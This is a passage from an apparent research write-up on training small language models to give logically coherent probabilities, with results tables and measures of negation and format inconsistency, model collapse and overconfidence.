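| Task and profit | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
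| Task and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| All three | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Training on the task alone made the model more accurate but not more coherent. Adding the profit penalty nearly eliminated the negation errors and more than halved the errors between formats. However, two of the four runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which lowered the average on the reasoning questions.

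Answering 50% to every question makes the profit penalty zero. The calibration term discourages this by adding a squared error of 0.25 for every statement whose truth is known. Eight of the ten runs were stable, exactly the minimum Dragonevskiy had set for success, and average accuracy on facts was slightly higher than with the task alone.

The calibration term alone also reduced negation errors, from 0.282 to 0.118, because it trains the model to answer both a statement and its negation correctly. It had no effect on disagreements between formats, which the profit penalty reduced.

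Some of the benefit extended to rules the model had not practised. One such rule is that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. The average profit on such groups of three statements fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015 after it, while training on the task alone raised it to 0.020. In the four-run experiment, the profit on conjunctions did not clearly change.

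In a similar experiment on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, training halved the format profit and left the median negation profit at almost zero. Dragonevskiy then tested a Russian phrase for "it is false that" which had not appeared in training. The median profit was 0.005, higher than with the familiar phrase but far below the 0.126 of the model trained on the task alone. All these tests used short factual statements built from templates, so it is still unknown whether such training would make forecasts more coherent.

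### High confidence at 7 billion parameters

On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the same training reduced the median negation profit from 0.118 to zero and the format profit from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs fell to 51% on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Reducing the weight on the profit or increasing the weight on calibration prevented the collapse in two further runs each, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

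Low profits are also harder to interpret at this size. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for nearly everything. Dragonevskiy measured confidence as 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an answer. In every type of test, at least nine in ten answers scored 0.70 or more, meaning they were above about 95% or below about 5%.

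Such a model can have a median profit of zero and still contradict itself often. If every answer is 0% or 100%, the two probabilities in a negation pair sum to 1, which gives no profit, or to 0 or 2, which gives the maximum profit of 0.5. If 40% of the pairs are contradictory, the median profit is still zero, but the mean is 0.20. Phi-3.5-mini shows a similar gap after training, with a median negation profit of almost zero and a mean of 0.076.

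Larger models are not always more confident. SmolLM3-3B, an open model from another developer, was much more confident about real subjects than invented ones, as a well-informed forecaster should be. Asking about invented subjects is therefore a useful extra test of whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge.
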